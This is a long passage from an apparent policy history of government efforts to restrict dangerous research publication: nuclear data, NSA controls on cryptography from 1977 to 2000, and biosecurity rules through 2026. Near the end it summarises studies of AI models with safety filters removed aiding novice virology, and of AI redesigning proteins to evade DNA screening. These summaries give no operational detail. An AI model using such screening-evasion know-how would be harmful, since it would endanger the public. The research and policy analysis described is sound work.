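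Officials have since had good reason to avoid a second attempt. In 2015 the Department of Energy asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb. He declined to make them all, and FAS's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) records that the department did not try to compel him or interfere with publication. The *New York Times* covered the dispute, and the book reached the top of Amazon's nuclear physics list. A lawsuit would have drawn even more readers to the disputed passages, and the government would have risked losing a doctrine that still leads people to comply with its requests without a court order.

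Authors cannot easily bring the question to court themselves. A federal court will hear a challenge to a criminal law before any prosecution only if the threat of prosecution is credible. The plaintiffs in *Holder* met that test partly because the government had already charged about 150 people under the statute. A writer worried about restricted data could cite only one injunction, from 1979, in a case the government later abandoned.

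## Cryptography: an attempt to extend the model, 1977 to 2000

In October 1978, less than five months before the government sued *The Progressive*, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by a director of the National Security Agency (NSA). He indicated that he would like power over research on codes like the power officials had over nuclear data. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. For decades it had done almost all American work in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, but now university researchers who had never seen a classified document were publishing on the subject.

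### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key, delivered safely in advance. That worked for embassies, which could send couriers, but not for strangers on a computer network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution called public-key cryptography. Each user has two mathematically related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key will unscramble it, and working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

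The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical system of this kind, known as RSA. After *Scientific American* described it, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. British government mathematicians had found the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but this did not stop the Americans from finding them.

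### What the NSA feared

The House Committee on Government Operations set out the agency's two main worries in 1980. Published research might show foreign governments that their codes were weak, or help them adopt stronger ones, and the NSA would then lose intelligence. It might also reveal methods like those in American equipment, which the government replaces slowly. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that some machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on others meant to last until 2030. (This is Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant to the National Academy of Sciences, not the historian Alex Wellerstein.)

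Inman told Congress that the academics had not yet found anything new to the government, but he was worried about what they might find in the next ten years. Hellman replied that most countries outside the third world already had secure codes, and that the United States, as the most computerised country, had the most to lose from weak ones. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could break only four per cent of the traffic it intercepted. Kahn was an outsider, though, and even four per cent might have included very valuable messages.

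### The warning letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman would present more. Meyer warned that the authors and the institute might be breaking the arms-export rules, which treated encryption devices as munitions and required a licence to send unpublished technical data about them abroad. In Meyer's view, an article that foreigners could read might count as an export. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

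Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was lawful and that the university would defend him if he were prosecuted, but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at the symposium. The lawyer thought a court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor, so in October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action.

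In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. It thought a review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The office considered the Atomic Energy Act perhaps the closest analogy, but noted that nobody seemed to have challenged the Act's controls under the First Amendment. The NSA therefore had a model in the nuclear law, but no court ruling that the model was constitutional.

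Inman rejected the opinion, citing a later appeals court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries*, which had upheld the rules in a case about missile components. But the court had upheld them by reading them narrowly, as covering data significantly related to specific items on the munitions list, and the Justice Department stood by its view. The department's opinion became public in 1980, when a House subcommittee released it.

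### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the NSA a firmer power. A patent normally makes an invention public. Under the Act, the Patent Office shows an application to defence agencies if it thinks disclosure might harm national security. If the head of an agency then says that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it. Anyone who disobeys risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

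Inventors have a right to compensation for secrecy orders, but the House committee called this right "more illusory than real". The committee heard that inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the military's patent board had requested. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

The Act is much narrower than the born-secret reading of restricted data, because an official has to decide about a particular invention. It also depends on the inventor applying for a patent. Inman said that a researcher who published the same idea in an academic journal would not have received an order.

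In April 1978 the NSA had the Patent Office send a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had invented a cipher device. The order forbade him to discuss the device's principles with anyone except federal agents and required him to report the names of people who had received his technical report. His department might already have sent copies to anyone who asked. Newspapers covered the case, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in the open literature.

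At about the same time, the agency obtained an order on an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell. Inman personally approved this one. His reviewers disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. Under the present executive order on classification, information is not to be classified if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The Patent Office lifted the order on the scrambler in October 1978, and Inman later conceded that the attempt had helped the inventors market it.

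By March 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. The government had protected some of its own most important cryptographic inventions by never applying for a patent.

### Inman's proposal for a law

In a speech in January 1979, Inman proposed that restrictions on publishing within the United States cover only a "central core" of information likely to do discernible harm. The government would bear the burden of proof and have to obtain a court's approval, perhaps from a special court that could hear secrets. Anyone who lost money because of a restriction would receive prompt compensation. Although he had taken the Atomic Energy Act as his model, its rules on restricted data give an author almost none of these protections.

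Any such law would have had to define the core without revealing its contents. Davida told Congress that theory and application were often hard to separate in computer science, because the new microprocessors could turn an almost abstract idea into a machine overnight. Senator McMahon had failed to draw a similar line between nuclear science and technique in 1946.

Congress never passed such a law. An internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes called Inman's bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect academic freedom. The House committee found no "shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, but warned that they might acquire that status by regulation or agreement if Congress did nothing.

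### Research grants

The NSA also tried to influence research through the National Science Foundation, which funded much academic work on codes. In 1977 two NSA officials told the foundation that a presidential directive gave the agency control of the field. The foundation had already checked and been told that no such directive covered research. It agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals, but kept the decisions for itself.

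In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, and Inman called the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results. The foundation gave him the grant that December, on condition that it could take up to sixty days to review any potentially classifiable results before he published them. MIT objected to the same condition in Rivest's grant and negotiated different wording.

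Reviewing proposals had an obvious weakness, because expert reviewers can judge only what an applicant expects to find. The NSA had approved the earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal was too general for anyone to "spot the threat".

### The voluntary review of 1981

With no prospect of a law, Inman turned to persuasion. The American Council on Education, a universities' association, formed a Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek security clearances, and it accepted as a working assumption the NSA's claim that publication could sometimes endanger national security. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning,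 1981) presented its conclusions in a leading computing journal.

Under the plan, authors could send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly suggest any changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice. Only Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could be the first step to a compulsory one.

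Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982. It raised security concerns about two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, gives a count of 25 papers by that year, also without mishap. On either count, the review seems to have burdened authors little. But these counts don't show that it prevented much harm, because the authors most likely to resist could choose not to submit their papers. The NSA worried about a "blockbuster" paper that might reach other researchers before the agency had finished reading it.

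*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, judged that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation. The system nevertheless lasted about a decade before it "fell apart," in Inman's words, as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It had begun under unusually good conditions, with a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood the work. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences offered the same conditions.

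### National Security Decision Directive 189

By 1982 officials were also worried that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American research in other fields, and a National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the problem that year. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken the country's security, but accepted a small grey area in which the government might limit the spread of unclassified research.

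President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 1985, left out the grey area between open and classified research. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control of such work at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work, except as a statute provides. Agencies must also decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant, so that researchers know the terms when they begin.

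The directive's exception for statutes leaves the Atomic Energy Act and the export laws in force, so the directive did not loosen the controls on restricted data. It also does not require agencies to fund research that worries officials. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the directive was still policy, and no later president appears to have revoked it, so it seems to still apply in 2026. A president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

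### Bernstein, Junger and the easing of controls

In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to software. The export rules let people send source code (the text of a program as programmers write it) abroad in a printed book, but required a licence to send the same code on a disk or over the internet. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, legally exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

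Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, at first even for the paper explaining his method. He sued, and in 1996 federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. By the end of that year President Clinton had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export list, but Patel struck down the new rules too.

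In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. It objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper review by a court. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. As in the *Progressive* case, the government's retreat prevented a final ruling on a prior restraint.

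Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The trial judge, who saw code mainly as a functional device, ruled against him. In April 2000 another appeals court reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming." This is hard to reconcile with the government's 1979 claim that technical data fall outside the First Amendment. But the court added that the government may regulate code for what it does, under a less demanding test than the one for prior restraints. It returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

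The Commerce Department had relaxed those rules in January 2000. Companies could now export most encryption products of any strength after a single technical review, and programmers could post open source code after notifying the government. The lawsuits contributed to this change, and so did the sales American firms were losing to foreign competitors. New America, a think tank, describes a sustained campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum.

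### Why the nuclear model did not transfer

If a bomb design becomes public, governments can still guard the scarce plutonium or enriched uranium needed to build the bomb. An encryption method needs only a computer, so once it was public, the government had no similar way to stop people from using it.

Unlike secrecy about bombs, secrecy about codes could also leave private businesses unprotected. By the late 1970s banks and other companies needed to protect their data, and Wallerstein noted that excessive secrecy could itself harm national security by leaving them exposed. Inman had thought that drug dealers were the only early buyers of encryption outside governments, until he visited researchers in California. In 2014 he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly strong systems could be ready to protect companies as well as the government.

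He also said that foreign users had adopted encryption more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was less dramatic than he had feared. Controls on products, which lasted much longer than the attempts to control papers, may be part of the reason. The NSA also influenced the national encryption standard of 1977. It wanted 48-bit keys, while IBM, the designer, had planned 64-bit keys. They settled on 56 bits, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as IBM's original plan.

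Most of the disputed work of the 1970s helped people to make codes. Publishing a way to break a code already in use is more dangerous, a problem that returned in 2026 when AI systems found weaknesses in encryption. An American rule could bind only researchers within reach of American law, and many of the best cryptographers were elsewhere. In October 2000, for example, the US government chose a design by two Belgians to replace its 1977 encryption standard.

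## Biology: review, redaction and funding conditions, 2001 to 2026

No American statute makes biological knowledge secret because of its subject, so an alarming discovery in a university laboratory does not automatically become a government secret. Officials can, however, classify research that the government owns or controls. Other laws limit who may keep certain dangerous pathogens and make it a crime to develop a biological weapon.

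In 1946 the US government had a near monopoly on knowledge of the bomb, and Congress wrote that monopoly into law. The government never had a similar monopoly in biology. President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, and much of what a weapon-maker would want to know also helps doctors, vets and vaccine companies fight disease. Thousands of civilian laboratories add to this knowledge. Pathogens also occur in nature and multiply, so governments cannot guard them as they guard plutonium.

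The remaining controls are grant conditions, which the government can set because it pays for much of the research, and journal editors' power to refuse papers. Directive 189 bars agencies from restricting the reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it, so the grant conditions have mostly concerned which experiments take place.

### Mousepox and the Fink report

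In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra, who hoped to control mouse plagues by making the mice infertile. They had altered the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not make people ill. To their surprise, the altered virus killed mice with natural resistance to the disease and some vaccinated mice, a result that nobody could have predicted from their original proposal. The researchers worried that someone might try the same with smallpox, but decided it was better to warn the public than to stay silent.

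The attacks of September 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, made papers on dangerous biology a political matter. In February 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, issued a joint statement on publication and security. They accepted that a paper's potential harm might occasionally outweigh its benefit to society, and said that authors should then modify the paper or journals should not publish it. They did not say how an editor should measure the harm.

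In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended that scientists consult a review committee before beginning any of seven kinds of experiment, such as work that would make a pathogen spread more easily. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, left decisions about publication to authors and journals and proposed a national board to advise everyone involved.

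The government created that board in 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. It could have up to 25 voting members, from fields including microbiology and law enforcement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, and 15 federal bodies sent nonvoting representatives. The board could not forbid anything, but in 2007 it proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still received no official response in late 2011, when the board received two papers on bird flu.

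### The bird-flu papers

The H5N1 strain of avian flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from birds, and it did not spread from person to person. Virologists wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which are commonly used to model flu in humans. The US government had funded both studies, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

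Fouchier announced his result in September 2011 at a conference in Malta. He called the experiment "stupid" and its success "very bad news", and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Newspapers seized on the story, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. By then the most important fact, that such a virus could be made, was public.

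#### The request to redact

Fouchier's team had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. In December the advisory board voted unanimously that both teams should remove the details needed to repeat the work before publishing. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board decided this mainly because it thought the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the security risk. The board worried less, at least at first, about accidents in other laboratories that tried to copy the experiments.

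The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the board. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research. Neither the board nor the department could order a journal to leave anything out. The board's chair said the board did not mean to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them, and the plan was to give approved researchers the full text.

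In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They defended their work as safe and important but acknowledged that the public debate was intense. They later extended the pause to about a year. It covered only laboratory work and did not address publication.

#### Why the board changed its mind

The redaction plan depended on a way to share the withheld details with the right people, but none existed. A public health laboratory in Indonesia or Vietnam, where the virus was circulating, had a better claim to see them than most American universities, but there was no agreed body to check who was asking. Export law was a further obstacle, because American rules exempted openly published research and a paper with a confidential part could lose that exemption. In February a meeting at the World Health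 Organization, attended largely by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Fouchier's revised text made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, a less frightening result than press coverage had implied. Officials also told the board how the findings might help surveillance. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome.

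*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No misuse of either has come to light, but as with Morland's hydrogen bomb article, that is only weak evidence that publication was harmless. The stronger argument for the reversal is that withholding the redacted details from the countries with the outbreak would lose much of the benefit of the research, while sharing them with those countries would mean trusting a long list of recipients.

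#### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government tried export controls, which the American government had not. European Union rules require a licence to send certain sensitive technology abroad, and Dutch officials held that these rules covered Fouchier's revised manuscript, which was going to a journal in Washington. In a 1977 letter about cryptography, Joseph Meyer had similarly argued that publishing a paper can count as exporting it. Fouchier at first said he would not apply for a licence, but he then applied under protest and received one in April 2012.

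His institution sued anyway, to establish that scientists did not need permission to publish. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled against it, finding that the exemption for basic scientific research did not cover the manuscript. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the ministry had been right to demand a licence. European virologists, much like American authors after the *Progressive* case, still faced a claim of official power that no higher court had confirmed or rejected.

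### A toxin sequence withheld by its discoverers

Withholding data went more smoothly in 2013, when the researchers chose to do it. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, from a case of infant botulism, in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. Because no existing antitoxin seemed to work well against it, they held back the gene sequence until a treatment was available.

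Unlike the bird-flu redaction, this one removed a single item and came with a condition for ending it. It resembled the 1940 arrangement in which physicists delayed publication but kept the credit. Its premise was mistaken, however, because other scientists later concluded that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence is now public. Outsiders would probably have noticed the resemblance to known types sooner if they could have compared the sequence with those already on file, so withholding it may have prolonged the alarm used to justify the redaction.

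### The unilateralist's curse

Barash and Arnon could withhold their sequence because only they had it. Withholding a result is much harder when several groups have it. Suppose that ten laboratories independently make a dangerous discovery that it would be a mistake to publish, and that each has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty laboratories, it rises to about 88%. To bring the risk for ten laboratories down to 10%, each would have to make the wrong judgment only about 1% of the time.

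The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group, even if the average group is sensible and nobody is reckless or selfish. Joliot-Curie's decision to publish in 1939 had the same effect on the physicists' plan, whatever his reasons.

The proposed remedy is for each group to give weight to the others' views, even if it remains convinced by its own reasoning. If the ten laboratories voted, and published only when at least six approved, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall to roughly one in 7,000. That figure assumes that their errors are independent. Voting would help little if the virologists all overlooked the same danger, as they may if they trained together and read the same journals.

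The same arithmetic applies when any one group can block publication. If publishing a paper would save lives, but each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65% chance that the paper stays hidden. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason for deciding together, not for giving every cautious party a veto.

A paper that one journal declines can still be published by another. In 2017 *Science* declined a paper by Canadian researchers who had synthesised horsepox virus, another relative of smallpox, partly because of the burden of handling dual-use research. *PLOS ONE* had its own committee review the paper and published it in January 2018.

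### Funding rules from 2012 to 2024

On 29 March 2012, during the bird-flu dispute, the White House issued a general policy on dual-use research (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). It applied to federally funded work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins if scientists could reasonably expect one of seven results, such as greater harmfulness or easier spread. The funding agency then had to weigh the risks and agree a plan to reduce them, and could refuse funding. The policy would have applied to both bird-flu studies at the proposal stage.

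Epstein thinks a narrower framework mattered more. The health department adopted it for H5N1 in February 2013, requiring a higher level of review and setting conditions that every project had to meet. The first was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. He argues that studying a pathogen that would be very unlikely to appear outside a laboratory protects hardly anyone, and that the most likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory. Another condition was that researchers would share their results broadly.

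In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of the accidents involved enhanced pathogens, but they undermined the assurance that good laboratories do not make such errors. A group of scientists called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks objectively. A rival group, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were often impossible to predict.

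In October 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. By then the rule on publication had changed slightly, from requiring that results be "broadly shared" to requiring that they be "responsibly communicated", which left room to withhold some information.

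#### How much the reviews caught

The department reviewed only four proposals under the 2017 framework in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals at American institutions, however, 63 of 361 respondents said their institution did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institutions or misunderstood the official term. Otherwise, most of the relevant research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

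The term "gain-of-function" added to the confusion because people used it in different senses. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul said that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Anthony Fauci, who ran one of the NIH's institutes, denied it. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful in some respect, while Fauci meant research that required the special review. Both could defend their answers, because biologists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property.

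In December 2022 Congress legislated on the subject for the first time, requiring a consistent policy for reviewing research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. The law covered only federally funded research, although Congress could have gone further. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that combined the earlier rules and widened the definition of the pathogens covered. The policy dropped the No Blue Sky condition without explanation, so a researcher could now argue that knowledge gained from an otherwise implausible pathogen might one day prove valuable enough to justify making it.

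### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH (2025) stopped accepting applications for such research and told institutions to search their existing projects for it by the end of June.

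The White House missed its September deadline, as Reason (2025) reported. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, a policy for "stopping high-risk life sciences research", on 20 July, more than ten months late. It replaced the 2024 policy and the older rules that the 2024 policy had absorbed. The government will no longer fund research that seeks any of seven dangerous results, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if significant harm to society could follow. The ban covers reviving extinct pathogens and creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

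The new policy has no list of pathogens. Researchers must decide whether a project might fall within the definition, and if so, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. An institution can lose its existing grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years over a wrong certification. A footnote qualifies the ban by requiring officials to weigh a project's contribution to medical treatments against its possible harm.

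Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy might be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, officials had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the definition covers such projects, it is a poor guide to which experiments might start a pandemic.

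#### What the policy means for publication

The policy is mild on publishing itself. Authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. But the plan a researcher agrees with a funding agency may include warning publishers before submission and other limits on sharing information. Officials can also consider information hazards when they weigh harm. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, a phrase the policy does not define.

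An agency could therefore use a grant to obtain a promise to limit publication, somewhat as the Central Intelligence Agency used Victor Marchetti's secrecy agreement. It is doubtful that such a term is consistent with Directive 189. The policy relies on the 2022 statute, but in that statute Congress asked for more public information about this research, where security allows, and did not plainly authorise limits on what researchers publish.

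Research done entirely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, is exempt from the rules unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory.

#### The position in December 2026

The July policy is in force, but many of the procedures for carrying it out are not. It gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues in practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed no such requirements and advised institutions to keep watching for them.

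These rules do not bind a company or foundation that takes no federal money. The United States Government encourages such institutions to adopt equivalent procedures, warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of future funding, and acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research would require a new statute. An institution that does take federal money must also report its privately funded dangerous research, but this requirement does not itself stop the research. A privately funded biologist who makes a dangerous discovery can still publish it if a journal accepts it.

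### Tiered access to data and designs

Since 2025 some scientists have tried again to set up limited sharing of the kind that failed in 2012. The first prominent attempt came from Microsoft, where Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann had studied whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the companies that make DNA to order would not recognise them. The Tech (2025) reports that at a workshop in 2023 the official responsible for biosecurity at the National Security Council advised against distributing their draft.

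The team warned the companies and helped improve their screening before it published. It still withheld some data and software, with the journal's agreement. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes tiers of access, and WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* explains that a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate reason to see the material. The bird-flu researchers had no such body to turn to. The arrangement is also easier to run because fewer people urgently need a paper about gaps in screening than one about a virus already killing people.

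Others want to apply tiers to data before anyone writes a paper. AI models trained on biological data can gain dangerous abilities from particular parts of it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, each with its own safeguards. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, recommends that governments and funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, reassess the restrictions regularly, and leave almost all other data open.

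The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that the restricted share, the data linking a pathogen's genetic sequence to dangerous properties, is 1%. It also describes the best evidence for restricting such data. Developers of two families of biological models left selected data, such as the sequences of viruses that infect humans, out of the training data, and the models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept their useful abilities.

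Restricting this material is difficult because much of it is already online. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that someone can take a model trained without the data and train it further on what was left out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, accepts that legitimate researchers need access, but objects to anonymous posting "where no one can track who downloads it". Her approach would do most good for results that nobody has released yet, and less for those published years ago.

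NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the software, with checks on users that depend on how risky the tool is. These tiered schemes are still proposals or voluntary, so scientists can ignore them. That is their main weakness, and also the main reason they raise fewer constitutional problems than the restricted data rules do.

### The case for openness

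Secrecy in biology does harm that secrecy about warheads mostly does not, because dangerous biological facts also help protect people. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and vaccine designers elsewhere began work within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed data levels would have worked in those weeks. Even a fast system would have had to verify laboratories around the world, including some that no official had heard of. An emergency exception could help, but only after someone recognised the emergency, which many governments had not done in January 2020.

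The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training before it risks banning experiments that help to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM represents the scientists who would lose funding, which is a reason to be cautious about its judgment of the risk, though not about its description of the work's purpose.

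David Baker, a protein designer who helped with the early stages of Microsoft's project, is another critic of secrecy. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and Church (2024) urged funders and journals to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse for not sharing methods. They would rather have DNA makers screen and record every order, which would shift control from the knowledge to the material, as with nuclear weapons.

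### Is information the bottleneck?

Withholding a paper could save many lives if instructions are all that people lack to cause a biological disaster, but it does much less if they lack skill, equipment or patience. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon and killed people with nerve gas instead.

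*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest experiment on the question. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together imitated the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use AI. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet without AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

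Only nine people completed the three core tasks: four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and tended to get further before stopping. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a slight disadvantage to a 2.6-fold gain. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

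The study compared AI with the internet, and all participants had access to published science, so it cannot show how much that science helps. The more relevant result for the publication debate is that about 94% of the participants failed even with the open literature and the supplies provided. Reading is evidently not enough for a novice working alone for two months. But a hostile government would use trained virologists, who already have the practical skill and might need exactly the detail that a journal left out. The mid-2025 models used in the study are also now well behind the best, so the finding about AI may already have been out of date when it was published.

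A second study suggests that testing designs is a bottleneck for experts too. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins to test whether AI tools could rewrite a protein so that it still worked but escaped screening. The tools could not yet do this reliably, and checking the results took considerable time, skill and money. An attacker would have to do the same checking, and could not learn from a paper alone whether a design worked.

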